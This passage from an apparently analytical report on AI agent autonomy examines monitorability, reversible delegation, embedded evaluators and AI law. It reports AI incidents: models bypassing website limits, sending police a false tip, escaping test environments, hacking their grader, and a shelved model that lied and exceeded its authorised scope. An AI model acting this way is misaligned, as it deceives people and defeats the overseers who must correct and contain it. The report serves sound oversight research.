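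The firm could easily overlook this because the monitor still runs and raises fewer alarms, which looks like good news. Unless someone tests the monitor again with the new model, the firm will keep reporting 80% in its safety documents. This is another form of the inheritance problem, because the firm carries over the old model's safety argument to the new model along with its passwords.

Evidence about how well a model's reasoning can be monitored can go out of date quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI found that its current models struggled to control their chains of thought, and judged this ability unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring yet. Control also tended to fall with further training after pretraining. By November, the company reported that reinforcement learning, which is part of that later training, could increase control. The two results may reflect different models or methods,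 but a safety case based on the March findings would have needed revising before the end of the year.

Developers have disclosed some of the decline in monitorability. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, but that its reasoning remained legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models.

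Researchers at the leading companies described the danger more than a year before Astra's release, so this case is an exception to Collingridge's view that people rarely see the need for control while change is still easy. If a more readable model that was about as capable was feasible, its absence is a remediable failure by Liebowitz and Margolis's definition, but outsiders can't tell whether such a model was feasible.

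### Methods that might compensate

Other monitoring methods could partly make up for a decline in readable reasoning if they improved fast enough. One approach is interpretability, which examines a model's internal activity directly. The simplest interpretability tools, called probes, look for a pattern of activity that tends to accompany a particular behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of AI reviewers and human responders. More advanced tools can help researchers investigate a model before release, but Taylor and colleagues judged in May that these tools were not mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them.

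Latent reasoning might not be completely opaque either. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) reports that researchers have trained decoders to turn a model's internal steps into text, and have partly recovered the intermediate results of mathematical problems. However, this falls far short of following an agent through a day's work.

Developers can also train models to be honest, for example by teaching them to report their own mistakes and violations. Most of this work is at an early stage. Many of the experts AISI interviewed thought that, with enough effort, it could become central to oversight as models came to need written reasoning less. They disagreed about whether honesty learned in training would carry over to real use. Monitoring that depends on a model's honesty is also least reliable when the model is dishonest, which is when oversight is most needed.

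A third option is to train for readable reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about what the model does next. The paper measures this by mutual information, the amount of uncertainty that reading the reasoning removes. If an agent is equally likely to delete a file or keep it, an observer starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning lets the observer predict the choice with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning removed about 0.53 bits.

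The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* improved monitorability in three models that the researchers had deliberately made less monitorable, and in models they had not degraded. It needs no examples labelled as good or bad, and it doesn't train the model against a monitor. These results are the best evidence that the decline is reversible, but the paper leaves open how well the gains survive further training. If each round of performance training erodes them, developers will have to repeat the extra training stage for every model, and will be tempted to skip it when a release is late.

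Whether AI reasoning stays readable therefore depends partly on developers' choices. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers consider monitorability when they choose an architecture, and that they return to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes less readable during training. But they thought a small loss of readability might be acceptable if a training method greatly improved a model's behaviour, and that a rigid promise to protect today's chains of thought could rule out better safety methods. In *Suspicious Minds*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue more firmly that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

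Competition makes the choice harder. Davies and Bearman think that most leading developers value monitorability, but that each may hesitate to accept the drawbacks of maintaining it without knowing that its rivals will do the same. This is the same problem as in the two-firm game, with readable reasoning in place of human review. They propose that developers regularly publish five indicators, including how legible the reasoning is and how much it improves a monitor's results. Each indicator had already been reported by at least one leading developer, but no developer had reported all five. Publication would make it easier to see whether a rival was still maintaining monitorability, and would embarrass a company whose figures fell. But embarrassment doesn't always change a company's plans. OpenAI released Astra even though its disclosure about the model had attracted a good deal of criticism,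 including from a US senator.

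## Cases in which autonomy was withdrawn

Several organisations withdrew or withheld autonomy from AI systems in the second half of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite concerns about monitoring it, but less than four weeks later decided not to release its planned successor. These cases are the best evidence against the claim that autonomy is hard to take back, though the strength of that evidence depends on how much anyone had come to rely on the autonomy.

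### Firms that returned to human approval

Among firms that use autonomous agents, the share that let the agents change live systems without human approval, or were preparing to, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Over the same month, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. Plumb (2026) reports these figures in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, using surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site.

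Each survey drew on a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat's readers and panel members. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of whom worked at firms that use autonomous agents. In a random sample of 118, the margin of error on the 56% would be about nine points either way, so sampling error is unlikely to explain a 19-point fall. A change in who answered is a more plausible explanation. More of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI (53%, up from 44%), although the fall was even steeper among those people, from 88% to 61%.

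Another reason to suspect the sample is that VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share of firms that fully trusted automated tests of their agents nearly tripled between June and July. Such a fast rise could reflect a real change in opinion or a change in who answered the survey.

The June survey shows where most of the change happened. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) put much the same question to 157 respondents, and counted firms without autonomous agents too. Counting August in the same way gives this comparison:

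| Changes to live systems without human approval | June (157 respondents) | August (140 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow them for some low-risk agents | 34% | 27% |
| Building towards them within a year | 33% | 20% |
| Rule them out for the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% |

The share of firms that already allowed unreviewed changes fell by seven points, which could easily be chance. The share that planned to allow them fell by 13 points. A firm that drops a plan doesn't have to rehire anyone or rebuild its release system, so the second drop is weak evidence about how hard it is to withdraw autonomy already granted. It does suggest that many firms had not yet committed themselves.

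Respondents' budgets didn't change with their intentions. In August, 30% expected their reliability spending to grow most on human review, compared with 31% in July. Yet keeping human approval will cost more as agents produce more work.

Nobody has established why firms became more cautious. One possible cause is failures after release. In August, 61% of respondents whose firms test AI before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. In July, however, VentureBeat had found that firms that had suffered such failures were moving towards autonomy faster than the rest, possibly because the keenest users of agents have both the most failures and the most ambitious plans.

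### Anthropic's tests on the live internet

In October 2026, Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions. In one case in July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders.

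The company could cut the connection at any time, but it first had to know that something was wrong. The false tip took about two months to detect and report. The police had marked it as spam, so nothing had drawn attention to the problem.

When Anthropic suspended internet access, it also promised better monitoring and more frequent reports, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026). The main drawback is probably that tests on copied websites are less realistic, and a model may more easily recognise them as tests. The company gave up very little output, because the suspension did not affect customers' agents or Claude's everyday work on Anthropic's code.

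In the summer, Anthropic found that Claude models had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, in one case because a contractor's test environment had internet access by mistake. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity testing of its unreleased models and briefly paused some internal tests. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that the outside tests later resumed under new controls. One of these, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, is a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

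This work took people away from other projects. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, starting in April. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet set security criteria before going back. The transfers began before the summer's incidents, so they can be only partly attributed to this withdrawal, but they give some idea of the effort needed to make autonomy safe enough to restore.

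### OpenAI's paused training and shelved model

After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some training for Astra, while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

OpenAI announced a pause even though competition should have made this difficult. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the announcement came days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In the two-firm game, a firm that restores caution alone loses customers to the other. OpenAI's pause was for weeks rather than years, and Anthropic soon disclosed pauses of its own.

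After a short delay, OpenAI launched its Astra model in early September and limited its strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported.

The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help. But *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported what it had done. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray,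 2026).

The decision meant OpenAI gave up a launch, but no customer had to change anything. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and OpenAI released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Nobody outside the company had given GPT-6.1 Astra any work, so OpenAI withheld autonomy rather than withdrawing it. The case shows that a developer can decline to release a more autonomous model when tests reveal a problem early enough, but it is poor evidence of what would happen if the same problem were found after a year of use.

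### Klarna's return to human staff

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, which Klarna equated to the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting people again, starting with a small trial, so that customers could always reach a person.

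The reversal took about 15 months and was only partial. Klarna kept the assistant, which still handled most enquiries, but customers could again bypass it. Klarna's step was also easier than the one facing the payroll firm, because a company can train someone to answer customers' questions in weeks, while training a reviewer to find a subtle fault in tax software takes years.

### Cruise and the Boeing 737 MAX

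Older kinds of automation offer cases with a longer record. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide.

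Cruise cut about a quarter of its workforce in December 2023. It put some cars back on the road in 2024 with people at the wheel, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of that year, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cruise never resumed driverless service in California. Waymo kept its permits and expanded, so the industry as a whole continued to gain autonomy after the regulator withdrew it from Cruise.

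The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder test because far more depended on it. The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, using readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. China's regulator grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed two days later, after most other countries had done so.

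The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, but more than four months after the first. After the first crash, it told airlines how pilots should respond and left the aircraft in daily use while Boeing worked on a fix. Its own analysis after that crash estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again after grounding it for 20 months. In January 2020, about halfway through, Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost the company more than $18 billion.

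MCAS returned in a weaker form. It now compares two sensors, acts only once each time it detects a problem, and can't push harder than the pilots can pull. Pilots must also train for its failures in a simulator.

### Conditions that made reversal possible

| Case | Who could order the stop | How the failure came to light | What could replace the lost autonomy | Dependence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
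| Firms surveyed by VentureBeat | Each firm | Unknown | Human approval, which most still had | Low, since many had only plans |
| Anthropic's internet access | Anthropic | Its own investigation, after a delay | Tests without the live internet | Low |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Tests before release | GPT-6 Astra | None among customers |
| Klarna's assistant | Klarna | Poorer service | New staff | High, but staff were easy to train |
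| Cruise's cars | California's regulator | A serious injury on a public street | Human drivers and Waymo | Low |
| Boeing 737 MAX | National aviation regulators | Two crashes | Other aircraft | High for Boeing and some airlines |

In every case, one body could order the stop without anyone else's agreement, and something could replace what it withdrew. Many firms lack even the first condition for their agents. In another VentureBeat survey, 21% of firms couldn't halt an agent's runaway spending in real time (Plumb, 2026, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*).

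Most of the systems were also still peripheral, as agents have been at most companies. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 6% fully trusted them with core processes (Fortune, 2025). That survey is more than a year old, and firms that have since moved agents into core work would face a different decision.

These favourable conditions tend to occur together, so we can't tell from six cases which matters most. The 737 MAX shows that regulators can stop a system people depend on heavily if they have clear authority and the failure is obvious. That dependence was reflected in the cost of the grounding and the long delay before the aircraft returned to service. China's regulator grounded the aircraft first even though Chinese airlines flew about a quarter of the fleet, so dependence doesn't neatly explain who acted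 first.

### A prediction that would separate the two views

If path dependence is strong, organisations should withdraw autonomy less often, more slowly and at greater expense as they come to depend on their agents. If path dependence is weak, they should keep withdrawing it after failures about as readily as they do now.

To test whether autonomy becomes harder to withdraw as firms grow dependent on agents, researchers could measure the share of serious failures that lead to a withdrawal, how many days each withdrawal takes, and how much it costs compared with what the agent earns. These measures are better than a count of withdrawals, which will probably rise simply because more firms use agents. Researchers would need the figures for the same firms over several years, along with some measure of dependence, such as how many reviewers each firm still employs.

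No published data measure how much work it takes to withdraw autonomy from AI agents. The closest figures are for replacing one model with another. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents to VentureBeat's October survey worked at companies that had swapped the model in a live system within the past year. Of these, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering work, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% found it almost as simple as changing a setting, so the payroll firm's one-line upgrade is unusual.

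This partly supports the path-dependence claim and partly weakens it. If changing models takes weeks, restoring a human role that the firm has dismantled probably takes longer. But those weeks also give the firm time to reconsider what the new model should have access to, so the new model may inherit the old one's access less automatically than it did at the payroll firm.

The known cases are also a selected sample. Suppose 200 firms would be wise to restore human review, and doing so is cheap for half of them and very expensive for the other half. If 60 firms in the first group and five in the second restore it, 92% of the reversals available to study will be cheap ones. A researcher who studied only those 65 firms would conclude that reversal is easy, although 95 of the 100 firms facing high costs never restored review.

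Selection can also have the opposite effect, making withdrawal look rarer and more dramatic than it is. Newspapers cover a grounded aircraft or a cancelled model, but not an engineer who quietly turns permission prompts back on after a bad week. There may be thousands of these small reversals.

The most informative case would be a firm that laid off its reviewers, ran its agents unsupervised for a year or two, and then tried to restore review. A failed attempt would be as useful to researchers as a successful one, but the firm would have little reason to publicise a failure.

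## Measures that keep delegation reversible

At the payroll firm, the cost of restoring review rose from 0.5 million to 6 million in 18 months, and nobody tracked it. The firm could have limited the increase by making the agent's access easier to withdraw, keeping its reviewers in practice and rehearsing work without the agent. These measures cost money every year, but most of the benefit comes only if the firm later wants to take autonomy back. Firms will therefore tend to do too little on their own, which is part of the case for outside assessors and for law.

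### Access that ends unless someone renews it

An expiring permission stops working on a set date unless somebody renews it, so an agent doesn't keep access just because everyone forgot to remove it. Renewals also give the firm an up-to-date list of what its agent can reach.

Narrow credentials let a firm withdraw part of an agent's access. If the agent uses one password for the salary table, the tax system and the bank account, the firm has to cut off all three or none. With a separate password for each, the firm can stop the agent from paying people but still let it answer questions about payslips.

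The firm could also tie each permission to a particular model, so that a new one could read data but change nothing until somebody had tested it. Most companies need weeks to swap models, so a review of access would add little delay. But sometimes the new model is safer, and the review keeps the old one in use longer. The scheme also fails if a vendor changes the model without telling the customer.

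These measures burden the firm that uses the agent, mostly by taking up staff time. A firm with 400 permissions that each last 30 days would have about 4,800 renewals a year, or 19 every working day, and whoever handles them will soon approve them without thinking. If only the 40 permissions that let the agent move money or delete records expire monthly, and the rest expire yearly, the total falls to about 840, or three to four every working day.

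There is little direct evidence on expiring permissions for AI agents, but websites have long proved their identity with certificates that expire, and the history of certificates suggests two ways such a scheme could fail. First, an expiry can interrupt a service. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's equipment cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in Britain. Second, renewal can become automatic. The longest permitted life of a web certificate fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in 2029, so website operators increasingly have software renew their certificates. Automatic renewal is fine for certificates because a short life still limits how long a stolen one is useful. But if a firm automated the renewal of its agent's permissions, the agent would again have standing access, and the records would make it look as though somebody had reviewed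 that access at each renewal.

### Supports for the people who supervise

Mitchell and colleagues, who argued that overseeing agents wears down the overseer, also list remedies. Some of these are for developers to build into their products:

- The reviewer records their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, which stops the recommendation from anchoring their judgement.
- At high-stakes moments, the software asks a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"
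- Before a consequential step, the agent offers several options to choose between, instead of one to accept or reject.
- The agent finishes a sensible unit of work and presents all the changes together, so that the reviewer can judge how they fit.

Employers would have to do the rest. They can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and split long jobs across shifts. They can also assign review to someone other than the person who wants the work finished, and drop productivity targets that penalize careful reading.

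One of the more promising proposals is to plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether reviewers catch them. Airport security already does something similar by adding fake weapons to the X-ray images screeners see. The reviewer in the earlier example read for 83 hours on average to find one real fault. If the employer plants five errors per 1,000 changes, the reviewer will encounter a fault, real or planted, about every 14 hours, which should help the reviewer stay attentive and in practice.

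Employers can also use planted errors to measure how well oversight is working, but the method is slow. At that rate, a full-time reviewer would take two months to review 20 of them. A reviewer who caught 15 would have a measured catch rate of 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Employers would need to combine results from several reviewers and make sure no planted error reached a customer.

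Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff performance. Once the score affects pay, staff have a reason to look for planted errors in particular, and the score stops measuring how well they catch real ones.

The evidence for most of these measures comes from other kinds of work, and a few are new. Early results suggest that people may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance on AI. A vendor that adds friction could therefore lose customers to one that doesn't.

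Breaks, rotations, separate roles, planted errors and later audits still work when a reviewer's judgement has declined, because they don't depend on the reviewer noticing the decline. A pop-up question does, and a tired developer may well click through it like any other prompt. The paper similarly argues that better explanations and logs would not be enough, since no interface can fix the fatigue of a very long session.

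### A payments team that works one day a month without its agent

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI. If the firm actually shuts the AI down during this exercise, it can test its software as well as its people.

Suppose a payments team lets an agent check and send its payments. One working day a month, the team disables the agent's credentials and does the work by hand. It gets through about half the usual volume and clears the rest with overtime, which costs 10,000 per drill, or 120,000 a year. Keeping the manual tools and instructions up to date costs another 80,000, bringing the total to 200,000 a year.

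After two years, a new model turns out to make subtle mistakes, and the team considers having people approve every payment again.

| Part of the reversal cost (millions) | Without drills | With drills |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what depends on the agent | 0.3 | 0 |
| Rebuilding manual tools and access | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Hiring and retraining staff | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Late and wrong payments during the change | 0.7 | 0.1 |
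| Total | 2.5 | 0.6 |

Restoring human approval would prevent 1.5 million in harm each year and cost 0.7 million each year in slower work. Over a two-year planning period, it is therefore worth 1.6 million before the cost of reversal. After that cost, a team that runs drills would gain 1 million by restoring approval, while a team that doesn't would lose 0.9 million and so lets the agent keep acting without approval.

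If the team can choose whether to go back, the drills are a good investment only if the chance of needing them is above 40%. They cost 0.4 million over the two years and cut the reversal cost by 1.9 million, but the benefit is only the 1 million the team gains by going back, because without drills it wouldn't have gone back at all. If the team had no choice, for example because a regulator ordered it to stop using the agent, the drills would save the full 1.9 million and break even at a chance of 21%.

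A firm that thinks a reversal unlikely could therefore reasonably decide not to hold monthly drills. If it ignores the harm to people whose pay goes missing, it will see even less reason to hold them. Quarterly drills would cost 0.12 million a year and break even at 24%, provided they kept the reversal cost as low as monthly drills would, but how often people need to practise is unknown.

These figures are invented, and their most important assumption is that practice keeps people able to do the work. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt this, because doctors' unassisted results fell even though they still worked without AI on some days. The later Norwegian trial was more reassuring.

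The case for testing the software is stronger. Netflix built a tool that shut down its servers at random during working hours, so that its engineers would design services that could survive a failure. Switching an agent off as a drill can similarly reveal a forgotten program that needs its output, while the team can still switch the agent back on.

Drills can also become too easy to show whether the team can work without the agent. The team may choose the quietest day of the month, leave the difficult payments until the next day, or rely on files that the agent prepared the night before. If the same two veterans do the manual work each time, the firm learns only that those two can still do it.

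### Limits on autonomy itself

Another way to keep delegation easy to reverse is never to hand over certain decisions. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI systems into five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
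| Router | Which path the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what details | What the available tools do |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, and whether to go on | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that the risks to people grow with each level of autonomy. At the lowest level, an inaccurate model prints a wrong sentence. A model with tools can choose the wrong tool, and over many steps its errors can build on each other. At the highest level, nothing limits what the system might do, and complete freedom to write and run code could let it override human control. The paper also argues that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

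The paper bases its argument on a review of research and of how companies describe their products, and on an analysis of values such as accuracy, efficiency and safety. Risk plausibly rises with autonomy, but the paper doesn't measure how steeply, and some benefits rise too. Justifying a ban requires evidence that the last step in autonomy adds more harm than benefit.

It's also hard to say which agents the ban would cover. The paper defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents routinely write and run new code, and they arguably stay within those constraints in a sandbox but not in bypass mode. The table alone would put the payroll firm's agent at the top level already in January, when a person approved every command.

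In 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published a scale that is more useful for oversight because it defines levels by what the person does, as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. On that scale, the payroll firm's engineers went from approvers to observers in March, and soon they were observing little. If the firm had recorded a permitted level for each task and required a manager's decision to raise it, someone would at least have had to notice the change. However, a firm can still call someone an approver when they approve everything without reading it.

 

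Some limits work without depending on anyone's attention. An agent without the bank password can't send a payment, however tired its supervisor is. The usual objection to limits is that step-by-step approval adds friction without safety, because people come to approve by habit. That is a good argument against asking a person about every command, but a much weaker one against limits like the withheld password. Mitchell and colleagues likewise want automated checks to handle whatever needs no judgement, and people to see only the decisions that do.

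### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Firms that use agents can't inspect how developers train and monitor the models. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while the developer is using a model internally. Many risks also depend as much on the developer's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

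Evaluators have also had limited freedom to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about the evaluation.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators will examine it and publish their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto what the six evaluators publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

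OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

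The terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* let the company redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's earlier principles also called for time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible if the finding is a security hole that attackers could use, but harder to justify if customers are already relying on the model. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under, which should help readers judge how much to trust a reassuring report.

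Researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but says it doesn't meet Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

Embedded assessors could help people notice problems sooner and let rival developers check that their competitors are keeping safeguards in place, but they don't make it cheaper for the payroll firm to restore review. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The arrangement is also voluntary, and a company could end it far more easily than the payroll firm could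 give up its agent.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely.

This duty was to take effect on 2 August 2026. In June the EU adopted amendments that moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in employment or education (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in regulated products, the date is now August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

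*Regulating AI Agents* finds a gap between the provider's duties and the customer's. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the customer, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige the customer to carry them out, so a firm could buy an agent with excellent controls and hardly use them. The customer must still assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if serious risks appear.

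Many agents will also fall outside the high-risk rules. The rules cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not the payroll firm's coding agent. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone isn't enough if such uses are foreseeable.

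The Act could even encourage some lock-in. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to launch early and then avoid redesigns, including ones that would improve oversight. If swapping in a stronger model doesn't count as a significant change, the new model could inherit both the old model's passwords and the exemption.

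American laws mostly concern the companies that develop frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

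Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three federal proposals that were pending in early December. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

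| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who must act | Reach over agents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Direct, for high-risk uses |
| EU AI Act, duties of users | Same dates | Organisations using those systems | Direct, but light |
| SB 53 | In force | Frontier developers | Indirect |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Start January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Indirect |
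| Federal proposals | Not law | Frontier developers | Indirect, by blocking a model |

None of the American measures in this table would require the payroll firm to keep a reviewer. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule resembles the charge in the two-firm game, but the developer would pay it. The firm that dropped review might pay nothing. Developers could pass the cost on through higher prices or stricter contracts, but this would encourage caution only if careful customers got better terms than careless ones.

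### Rules that outlast their purpose

Rules can also become hard to reverse. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of each powered vehicle, and Parliament didn't exempt light vehicles until 1896. A law that required a person to approve every payment by an agent could last just as long. Even if approval became a formality, firms would keep paying for it, customers would trust it, and firms couldn't legally replace it with a better automated check. People employed to approve payments and companies selling approval software would have reasons to defend the rule.

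Article 14 avoids much of this by requiring effective oversight without prescribing a method, but a firm may satisfy it on paper with a reviewer who approves everything. A rule could instead require the whole review process, human or automated, to catch a stated share of planted errors, and could expire unless lawmakers renewed it. Regulators would then need staff who could devise realistic errors and keep them secret from the firms being tested.

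## Whether the window for correction is closing

The window for correction is the period in which people can still notice a mistake in how they use agents and undo it at a cost they can accept. At the payroll firm, restoring review was worth 4 million over the firm's two-year planning period. If the cost of restoring it rose steadily from 0.5 million to 6 million over 18 months, it passed 4 million after about eleven and a half months. The firm's window closed then, because going back would have lost it money from that point on, although nothing happened that anyone there would have noticed.

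### Four ways a window can close

A window can also close for reasons other than cost. Most of today's evidence concerns mistakes that nobody notices.

| What closes the window | Example at the payroll firm | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the mistake | The agent underpays some employees and nobody reads its logs | Fairly strong: reviewers approve more as they gain experience, and some newer models are harder to monitor |
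| Undoing it costs too much | The reviewers have left and customers expect weekly releases | Thin: hardly any firms have reported trying |
| Nobody has the authority to act | The fault lies in the model, which the firm doesn't control | Mixed |
| The agents resist | The agent keeps copies of itself where the firm can't delete them | Very little |

The US government has shown that it has the authority to act quickly against a finished model. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-2026, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Both interventions affected who could use existing models, but did not limit how fast the companies could develop new ones.

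The nearest thing to evidence of resistance is the summer's incident at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the company's systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. But they didn't stop OpenAI from pausing its training afterwards, so the failure was in containing the agents, not in correcting them. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet. A botnet runs on a network of hijacked computers, so no company could end it by switching off its own servers.

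### The argument in five premises

One firm's window can close without much harm to anyone else. The claim that the window is closing for agents in general needs five premises:

1. People are making serious mistakes now that they will want to undo later.
2. The amount of agent work that needs checking is growing faster than the capacity to check it.
3. Mistakes become more expensive to undo the longer they stand.
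4. Companies and governments will respond too slowly.
5. Nothing will make correction affordable again afterwards.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step in an argument like this doesn't automatically support the rest.

People are certainly making mistakes with agents, but firms will fix most of them during normal work. The argument depends on mistakes that are serious and stay hidden, such as trusting a monitor that stopped working well when the model changed, which some firms have probably already done.

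The cost of correction probably rises at firms that reorganise around their agents, but nobody has measured how fast. Anyone who predicts when the window will close has to guess that rate.

### How soon checking capacity could run out

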